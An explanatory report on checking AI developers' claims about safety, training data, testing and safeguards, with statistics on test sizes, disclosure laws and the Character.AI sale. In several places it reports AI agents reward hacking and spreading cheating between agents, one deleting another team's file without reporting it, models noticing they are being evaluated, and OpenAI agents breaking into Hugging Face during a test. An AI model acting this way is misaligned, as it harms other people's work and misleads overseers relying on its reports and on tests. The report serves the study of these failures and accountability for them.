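Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. For 13 successes out of 61 claims, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 13% to 33%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the claims come from only 16 documents, and a developer who words one claim loosely is likely to word others loosely too. The result also doesn't mean that the other 79% are false.

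In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (short documents describing a model) on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many developers' models. The scale follows the approach of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes principles for AI.

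| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The middle row is the remainder after subtracting the two grades Mahule reports. Safety claims had the weakest support, and the gap between them and the other claims is wider than the table shows, because the first column includes safety claims.

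Mahule estimated by resampling that the overall figure is between 33.5% and 42.8%. The textbook formula for 412 independent claims gives almost the same range, 33.4% to 42.8%, which suggests that the resampling treated claims from the same card as independent. If so, the range is too narrow. It also doesn't account for errors of judgement. Each study has a single author, and if that author did all the grading, we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. This matters more for the smaller study, where changing six grades in the same direction would turn 21% into 11% or 31%.

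Chaudhury's 21% and Mahule's 38.1% measure different things, so they don't show that Mahule's documents are nearly twice as good. Chaudhury asked whether a reader could check a claim from the published information, while Mahule asked how well the documents supported it. A developer might back a claim with a detailed report by outside testers but keep their prompts secret, so the claim has support but nobody can repeat the test. Another might publish the prompts and the model version but no results, so anyone can test the claim but nothing yet supports it. The samples also differ, because Chaudhury studied what the leading developers publish about themselves, while Mahule's sample includes Hugging Face model cards, which anyone can post, and HELM reports, which come from people who test models for a living.

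### One component, rewritten

Suppose the invented company with the teenagers' assistant also writes, "Our age filter moves young users into the restricted version." The hardest part of making this claim checkable is specifying how the filter determines a user's age. ChatGPT's filter uses signals such as what time of day someone is active and how long the account has existed. An outsider would have to recruit real teenagers to test such a filter properly. But any adult can type "I am 14" and see whether a filter responds, so the rewritten component covers only users who state their age in the chat.

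| Field | What the original sentence leaves unclear | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Version and product | Which apps, plans and countries | All versions of the free and paid consumer apps that the company runs in the United States during the period |
| Property | Whether "moves" means a new label or actual restrictions | The age setting reads "under 18", and the restricted version is on |
| Threshold | How many teenagers the filter may miss, and how many adults it may restrict | The filter moves at least 95% of accounts whose users state an age from 13 to 17, and at most 5% of those whose users state an adult age |
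| Conditions | What the filter responds to, and how quickly | The account has an adult birth date and no identity check. The user states the age in English on three different days. The company has 48 hours after the third statement |
| Period of validity | Whether the claim survives an update | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Evidence | Whether anyone tested it | The company publishes a trial on 400 accounts, half with each type of stated age, including its scripts, dates and every result |
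| Inspection | Whether outsiders may test it | Any adult may repeat the trial on up to 40 accounts, and the company will not suspend them for it |
| Consequence | What follows a failure | The company publishes the failure within seven days and withdraws the claim. Until a new trial succeeds, it restricts an account as soon as the user states a teenage age once |

A stranger could now open 40 accounts, state a teenage age on 20 of them and an adult age on the others, and check the existing ChatGPT setting that shows whether it treats an account as belonging to someone under 18. Four or more failures among the 20 teenage accounts would be strong evidence against the claim, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the filter moves 95% of teenage accounts and the trials are independent.

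A good result from such a small trial is much weaker evidence. If the filter missed one teenage account in five, the stranger would still see fewer than four failures about 41% of the time. The component therefore includes the company's larger trial.

The 48-hour limit is the company's choice. OpenAI has said that its own filter can take up to two weeks, and a component with a 14-day limit would be just as checkable. Some parents would find two weeks far too long, but they would know the limit before they signed up.

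### What precision costs

The rewritten component is easy to satisfy without protecting many teenagers. The company could add a rule that looks for "I am" followed by a number from 13 to 17 and switches the account after the third match. That rule would probably pass every trial. But a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date to get the adult version has little reason to announce her age on three different days. The rewritten component no longer covers her, as the original sentence vaguely did.

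The company could keep a second, broader component for teenagers who never state their age. It might run a trial with families who agree to take part, publish the share of teenagers the filter caught, and let an auditor examine the records. An outsider couldn't repeat that trial, but the company would still have to report a figure. If it publishes only the narrow component, success there would not be evidence about age detection in general.

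Precision also takes work. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full claim inventory for a research paper could take several hours to write. A consumer product may need dozens of components, which few parents would read. The short sentence can stay on the product page if it links to the longer text and claims no more than that text supports.

Some details should stay secret. Brundage and colleagues accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many facts relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper on how verification can undermine accountability, notes that companies commonly justify limits on access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. For an age filter, the security argument is strong for some fields and weak for others. A list of the exact signals and their weights would help a 14-year-old avoid detection, but knowing that the filter misses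 12% of people her age would help her very little. A company can therefore keep the signals and weights secret and still publish the filter's threshold and error rate.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose matching the strength of a claim to outsiders' access to the evidence. If a developer releases the prompts, scoring rules and version, the claim carries ordinary scientific weight. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a statement on whether it is adequate. The claim then has strong but qualified support. Developers might cite danger to avoid scrutiny, so reviewers could challenge the decision to use confidential review. Samadi similarly gives a redacted document partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why, and leaves enough public to assess the claim.

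Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a developer mention a result only as context if even a confidential panel can't see the evidence for it. Under that rule, a company could say that it runs an age filter and that complaints haven't risen in 90 days, but it couldn't cite the filter as evidence that the assistant is safe for a thirteen-year-old.

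## Claims about training data and user data

A company that calls its training data "responsibly sourced" can be making claims about at least five things: where the data came from, whether the company had permission to use it, what was filtered out, whether personal or children's data remains, and whether the company trains on users' conversations. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a developer could license every book in its collection and still train on a fourteen-year-old's chats. Most of the evidence for these claims is in records that outsiders never see.

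The table shows what outsiders can learn about each assertion. It draws partly on *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper from Stanford that compares the disclosures laws require with those needed to meet the laws' goals.

| Assertion | From public documents | From querying the model | Only from internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sources the company chooses to name | Hints that a particular text was included | Whether the list of sources is complete |
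| Permission | Licensing deals that either side has announced | Nothing | Contracts and records of consent |
| Filtering | A description of the steps | Occasional signs of a large omission, such as test questions left in the data | The filtering code, and the data before and after |
| Personal or children's data | Whether the company admits to having any | Sometimes a real person's details | How much there is, and whose |
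| Users' conversations | The privacy policy and the opt-out setting | Rarely, a phrase that a user planted | Whether the company respected the setting |

Checking that a company used a source it listed is easier than checking that it listed every source. A tester can take known texts from a listed source and look for traces of them in the model, but to find an unlisted source, the tester has to guess what it might be. The claim "The training set contains no conversations from under-18 accounts" is harder to check for the same reason.

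Even an auditor with full access couldn't confirm that claim by sampling. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from the training set and finds none from an under-18 account. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%, but 0.1% of 100 million conversations is 100,000. To confirm that there are none, someone has to match every conversation to an account. That is simple if the company stored account numbers with the text, but it may be impossible if the company removed them to protect users' privacy. Matching would also miss any user under 18 who gave a false birth date.

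### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to test whether a given text was in a model's training set. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it saw in training. For a text of n words, w₁ to wₙ, a simple score is

L = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

A low score means the model predicted the text well. The tester compares this score with the scores of similar texts that were certainly not in the training set, and flags the text if its score is unusually low.

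A single test result seldom proves much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 30% of texts from the training set and 5% of other texts. A parent who thinks there is a 50% chance that the company trained on her son's essay should raise her estimate to 86% if the test flags it, but lower it only to 42% if it doesn't. If she had started at 5%, a flag would raise her estimate to 24%.

A publisher with thousands of articles can get stronger evidence by comparing the share of its articles that the test flags with the 5% expected by chance. But the comparison texts have to be very similar to the articles. If they are all newer, for example, the test may be detecting changes in topic and vocabulary.

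Some problems would remain even with better statistics. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on it. Many sources also overlap. A model may have memorised a newspaper article from a forum post that quoted it, and the test can't show which copy the developer used. The paper also cites research in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

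The two sides may disagree about what counts as being in the training set. A lawyer who searches the data for exact phrases would miss a paraphrase or translation of the same work. Even if both sides agree that a text was there, they can disagree about whether the developer had permission to use it.

A user can get stronger evidence by planning ahead. They could switch off training, type a unique invented sentence (known as a canary) into a chat, and later check whether a new model can complete it. If it can, that is strong evidence that the developer trained on the chat anyway. If it can't, the user learns little, because the model may not have memorised one sentence or the developer may have filtered it out. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which data a model learned from without revealing that data, but they are not yet practical for a family.

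### What developers have to publish

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. According to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*, it covers systems that developers released or substantially modified after 1 January 2022. The summary must include:

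- the sources of the data and the purpose each one serves
- the approximate number of data points, which developers may give as a range
- whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed it, and when it collected it
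- whether and how the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

The list touches on most of the five assertions but doesn't separate children's data from adults'. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, and legislators changed this to a high-level summary after industry groups objected. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law never defines "high-level".

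The European Union's AI Act requires a similar public summary from providers of general-purpose models. The summary must cover the types of training data and whether any of it is under copyright. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for these summaries, which providers post on their own websites. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The common template makes companies easier to compare than in California, where each developer chooses its own format.

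The first Californian summaries are vague. OpenAI's lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also says the company takes steps to reduce personal information and that users can opt out of training. Google published one brief statement for products from its advertising tools to the Gemini chatbot. It says datasets "may include or reference" protected material and that some include personal information. Anthropic wrote the most detailed summary of the three and tried to cover every item in the law.

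In its summary, OpenAI states that it may train on users' information and that users can opt out, but a parent can't tell from this whether the company trained on her son's chats. Later summaries may not be much better because, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers were waiting to see what the largest companies published.

### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three fallacies in laws of this kind, and describes each as a gap.

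The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports that AB 2013 aims to let consumers compare competing systems and decide how much to trust them. A general statement about personal information may help someone who wants to avoid every product that uses it. Someone who wants to know whether a company used their own data needs membership access, the ability to ask whether a particular document is in the dataset, which no current law requires. An auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represent a population fairly.

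The first enforcement problem is getting companies to publish the required information. California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so enforcement will probably rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs in California must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, which is difficult. The EU can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A candid summary can also attract copyright or privacy lawsuits, so a developer may find it cheaper to stay silent. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

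Regulators then have to check that the published information is true. The statements AB 2013 requires are too general to test by querying a model. Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, show that enforcement can be weak even when testing is possible. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling. Anyone can still buy a food product and have a laboratory test it, which isn't possible with a training set.

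The impact gap remains even if a disclosure is accurate. Consumers may not understand it, or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" protected works is similarly low-risk, because it is true whether they contain one such work or millions.

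The paper advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that can't be verified unless they also create processes to support verification. The second half of that advice is important because, without it, a legislator might drop questions about consent or children's data on the grounds that outsiders can't check the answers, and parents would know even less. It would be better to keep the questions and give a regulator or an auditor access to the records. Even an unchecked answer has some value, because a former employee or a lawsuit may later prove it false. The US Federal Trade Commission has already challenged claims about training data in its case against the facial-recognition company IntelliVision.

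### Whether a promise about chats survives a sale

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the company's privacy policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Many users would probably have taken this to mean that nobody could buy their chats.

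The policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to document earlier versions. The chatbot had promised more than the policy did, telling users who asked whether their chats were private that nobody would share them without the user's explicit permission.

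The first contract to sell the whole Character.AI platform, signed in November, gave users little protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI made statements in it about consent, age checks and minors, but that these expired when the sale closed. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, made no commitment about privacy after that date. The contract also required a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without further consent.

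Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had told Smalley in October, before the contract existed, that the old policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a change. The court's order will largely determine which view proves right.

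*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. Users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The announcement makes another umbrella claim in describing the buyer as committed to Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards".

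If the court approves these terms, adults' chats will go to a new owner despite the sentence about not selling personal information. The exclusion gives minors more protection, but it may not cover all of them. It depends on the company knowing who is under 18, so the chats of a fifteen-year-old who gave an adult birth date could be transferred too. It may also not cover chats that a user wrote at 16 if that user has since turned 18. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the states' court filing, which argued that state law protects chats that users created as minors.

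The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained them on children's chats, removing the children's accounts would not undo that training. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it could establish how the company had built the models.

A commitment about user data should state what happens if the company is sold or goes bankrupt. "We will not transfer your chats to a new owner unless you agree at the time" is much clearer than "We do not sell personal information", although a bankrupt company may ask a court to release it from the promise. A commitment to delete every chat after 30 days gives stronger protection, because a buyer can't acquire deleted chats. This holds only if the company also deletes its backups and hasn't already trained on the chats.

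## Claims about testing

"Rigorously tested" is easier to check than "responsibly sourced" because outsiders can often test a company's product but can't rebuild its training set. It is only partly easier, because "rigorously tested" combines at least six assertions.

| Assertion | What outsiders can find out on their own | What depends on the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran a test | Whether it published a description and results | Dated logs of the test |
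| It tested the released version | Whether its report names a version and settings | Whether they match the product on sale |
| It tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities | Whether other testers get more out of the model | The time, tools and methods it used |
| The test measures what the company says it measures | Whether the published sample questions fit the claim | The full set of questions and the grading |
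| The company reported every result | Gaps between the tests it announced and the results it published | A list of all tests, including abandoned ones |
| The result affected the release decision | Whether the company released a model that missed a published threshold | Who could have stopped the release, and what they knew |

Outsiders can refute these claims more easily than they can confirm them. If independent testers quickly get a model to do something its developer said it couldn't do, the developer didn't try hard enough. If the testers fail too, they may have made the same mistake as the developer.

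The effort put into a test, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change its conclusion. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ten long hacking scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, but the model succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. A developer that allowed one attempt per scenario would expect about six successes. The higher figure matters more for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because an attacker can keep trying.

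Results also depend on who does the testing. In public competitions included in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests run by a security start-up, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever got a model to break its rules. Three testers picked at random from all the participants would all fail about 40% of the time, and a company that hired three who failed could truthfully report that nobody broke its safeguards. The figures don't measure skill alone, since some participants probably made only a few attempts.

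A test can also measure something other than the ability it is named for. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. The model may have learned about the old flaws in training, in which case the higher score partly measured memory.

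Which version of a model to test depends on the claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and two other OpenAI models before testing the models on a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. A claim about what customers can get the models to do would need a test with the safeguards on.

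### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the company with the teenagers' assistant runs 300 crisis conversations and finds no dangerous replies. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

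With n = 300, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.5%. If teenagers have a million crisis conversations with the assistant in a year, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 dangerous replies.

To support a bound of one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean trials. Software could run them in a few weeks, but somebody also has to judge the replies. At a minute each, judging them would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one clinician. The company could use another AI model as the judge. If the judge misses a share m of the dangerous replies, the bound from n clean trials becomes about 3/(n(1 − m)). A judge that misses one in ten raises the bound by about 11%, while one that misses half doubles it. To estimate m, the company could give the judge replies that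 clinicians have already marked as dangerous.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a company would then need about 470 trials in total with no second failure.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which test prompts often aren't. The 300 conversations might consist of ten situations with 30 wordings each. If the assistant handles every wording of a situation the same way, the company has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

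### Why test prompts are not a sample of use

Even 3 million clean trials support a bound on the failure rate only for the kind of conversation the company tested. For the bound to cover ordinary use, the company would have to sample its test conversations at random from ordinary use, which developers rarely do. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on "challenging requests drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Testing hard requests is sensible because random ones would mostly be routine and reveal few problems, but the resulting failure rate doesn't give the rate in ordinary use, which may well be lower.

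The error can also go the other way. The failure rate in use is an average over types of conversation, weighted by how common each is:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of use × failure rate for that type)

In a hypothetical example, the assistant fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. If 95% of the test conversations are short, the measured failure rate will be about 0.35%. If 40% of teenagers' real conversations are long, the failure rate in use will be about 2.1%, six times as high. The company can correct for this difference if it knows the share of long conversations in both the test and real use and has tested enough long ones, but it can't correct for a type of conversation it never thought of.

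Random sampling helps less when somebody is trying to cause a failure, because attackers choose the prompts that work. Zou (2025) warned in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. In the public competition Zou described, about one chat in 25 produced a violation, yet attackers eventually succeeded against every agent tested. The same results could therefore support a claim that agents resisted about 96% of attacks or a claim that every agent failed.

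A model's surroundings can matter as much as its prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. If a developer sells agents as a team, testing them one at a time doesn't measure how often they cheat together.

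### What a test report should contain

Companies can make a weak safety record look strong by publishing selectively. Suppose a model fails in 1% of trials. A test with 100 trials will show no failures about 37% of the time, so a company that runs five such tests has about a 90% chance of getting at least one failure-free result to publish. Readers can guard against this only if the company announced its tests in advance or discloses how many it ran.

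STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, at first in chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the ability and the threat the test concerns; any results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability; a sample question with a response.
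- **Construction and grading:** the number of questions; their type and the scoring method; the origin of the grading criteria and the quality checks. If people did the grading, the report describes them, their process and how far they agreed. If a model did it, the report names the model and any changes to it, describes the process, and says whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders.
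- **Elicitation:** the exact version; the safeguards active during the test and any adjustments for them; the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities.
- **Performance:** representative figures such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline:** if people took the test, who they were and how the developer recruited them, their scores and any differences from the AI's test, and how the developer got their best performance. If nobody did, the reason, and an alternative comparison with an explanation.
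- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; findings that would have falsified it, and whether the developer registered them in advance; predictions about near-term performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements.

Most of the six assertions in "rigorously tested" have a counterpart here. The two items on falsification and time are especially useful for the release decision. If a report names no result that would have changed the conclusion, or the results arrived the day before launch, the test probably couldn't have stopped the release. Complete reporting is covered least well, since a developer could meet every criterion for the tests it describes and leave out another test.

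STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer can score well by candidly describing a poor test. It accepts a published statement from an independent third party in place of hazardous details, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues do. There is little evidence on compliance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares only three reports with the checklist, all from before STREAM existed, so it can't show whether the standard has changed what developers publish.

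*Audit Cards* focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. It proposes that evaluators report on three principles and six features. For each of these, it scores 20 reports on leading models, published from 2023 to early 2025, as 0 (no information), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive).

| Item | What the evaluator reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Reasons for the choice of methods and metrics | 1.10 |
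| Assumptions | Premises, such as how the test relates to real outcomes | 0.56 |
| Limitations | Limits on what the findings can support | 1.30 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope, goal and type of evaluation; plans to repeat it; changes that would make it obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the system, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
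| Integrity | Selection and payment of the evaluators | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent review, contact details, corrections, a plain summary and definitions | 1.10 |

The overall average was 0.86. Scores ranged from 0.22, for Mistral's report and DeepSeek's R1 report, to 1.44, for Google's Gemini 1.5 paper. Companies described their procedures fairly well but said little about who did the work and on what terms. The scale is coarse and reports may have improved since, but this pattern is plausible. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings obsolete, so a reader couldn't tell whether an update had already done so.

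Some evaluators now disclose much more about access and integrity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and staff from the evaluation group METR investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. It also discloses that OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR noted gaps. These facts help readers judge the findings, but they don't show whether the free credits or the limits on scope influenced them.

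The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, provides the same kind of information about funding. Donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and donations from those of OpenAI employees made up 6%. Readers can then judge for themselves whether 32% is too high.

### A test run by outsiders

Gray Swan launched its tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December 2026. The reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

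OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal calls these figures shares of scenarios, but a share of 25 scenarios would have to be a multiple of 4%.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, though chance can't plausibly explain the gap between scores of 0.8% and 62.8%. The test has 25 scenarios, which also limits what a good score can show. Even if a model cheated in none of them, and Gray Swan had picked them at random from all similar scenarios, the model might still cheat in up to 11% of the others.

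The benchmark supports a fairly narrow component, such as "Agents using GPT-6.2 Astra seldom cheat on tasks like Gray Swan's, and cheat less than those using most rival models." This claim relies on an outside company, Gray Swan, rather than on OpenAI's own tests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents readers from rerunning the test. The company also has ties to the industry. It says it pays for its public tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* identifies its co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the ranking, in which Anthropic's newest models also did well, but a company that quotes the score should mention them.

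Deciding whether an agent cheated can be difficult too. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that evaluators usually rely on human inspection or a model as judge, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds detectable shortcuts into the tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one, which makes counts of those shortcuts more reliable. AISI uses a model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

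A cheating rate of 0.8% doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe. The same model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network with its safeguards off, which is a matter of ability, not honesty. Rankings also change with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Cheating may also be a small part of what goes wrong in practice. Of the 3,607 unverified user complaints about AI agents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a classifier labelled 6.0% as reward hacking, 17.2% as destructive actions and 43.4% as overeagerness. The labels overlap, and Gray Swan's definition of cheating appears broader than that site's reward hacking label, since the deleted file would probably count as a destructive action there.

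### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less than its predecessor. But the new model also recognised much more often, in its written reasoning, that it was being evaluated. The improvement may be real, or the model may have behaved better because it noticed the test.

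Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant recognises 90% of test conversations and handles them perfectly, but fails in 5% of the rest. Its failure rate will be 0.5% in the test, but 5% in ordinary use if it never suspects a test there. If it completes 300 trials without a failure, only the 30 it didn't recognise are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1% to about 10%.

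In practice, the tester doesn't know the 90% figure. The model's written reasoning gives only a minimum, since a model can notice a test without writing that down. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading this reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. A tester can check for this by running the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, or by replaying real conversations with users' permission. If the model fails more often in more realistic settings, the original test result was too favourable.

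A company could state how often its model mentioned being tested and whether its failure rate differed in those trials. "No dangerous replies in 300 trials, in 40 of which the model mentioned a test" is a better claim than "No dangerous replies in 300 trials." Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, stops a model from memorising them, but the model may still notice that a scenario looks staged.

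If a model can tell it is being tested, that casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could be low partly because the model behaved better when it noticed the test, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs whether or not it noticed. Gemini might cheat less when it believes the work is real, but Google would need evidence from real work to show that.

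## Claims about safeguards

Safeguards are the controls a company puts around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on network access, and monitoring. They matter most when the model itself misbehaves. "We have strong safeguards" combines five assertions:

- Existence: the control is in place.
- Coverage: it applies to stated products, users and internal uses.
- Effectiveness: it stops a stated share of a stated kind of harm.
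- Continuity: it keeps working after updates, at weekends and as models improve.
- Adherence: the company does what its own safety policy requires.

Effectiveness is hard to state when a company relies on several controls at once. If each of two controls misses one attack in ten and they fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If a single fault disables both, as many as one in ten can get through. A customer who knows only how well each control works therefore can't calculate how well they work together.

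Whether a company adhered to its policy depends on how it worded the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, requires extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high hacking ability. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Because of that ambiguity, even an auditor who could see every safeguard might be unable to decide whether OpenAI had followed its policy, and a finding that it had would not show that the policy was strong.

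### What outsiders can sample

Anyone with an account can test a filter on a public chatbot, but outsiders can't test the controls a company uses internally. These include containment (keeping a model inside its test environment), monitoring of internal agents, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

| Component | How an outsider can check a public filter | What someone would need to check an internal control |
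|---|---|---|
| Existence | Send a prohibited request and see whether the chatbot refuses | An inspection of the system |
| Coverage | Repeat the request on each app and plan | A list of all internal models and tests, with the controls on each |
| Effectiveness | Send several hundred varied requests and count the failures | Results from people or models hired to break in or out |
| Continuity | Repeat the trial every month | Logs of alerts, outages and changes to settings |
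| Adherence | Compare the product with the published policy | Records of who approved each test, and why |

The protection of model weights is especially hard to judge from outside. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and has good reason to hide the theft, so the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that the protection works. When researchers graded companies on their White House commitments, the companies generally scored poorly on weight security.

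Good results on the public product don't apply to internal systems, because companies often run the same model internally with different safeguards. In July 2026, that difference led to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. It ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, as AISI did when it tested OpenAI's models. This left only containment and monitoring to protect everyone else.

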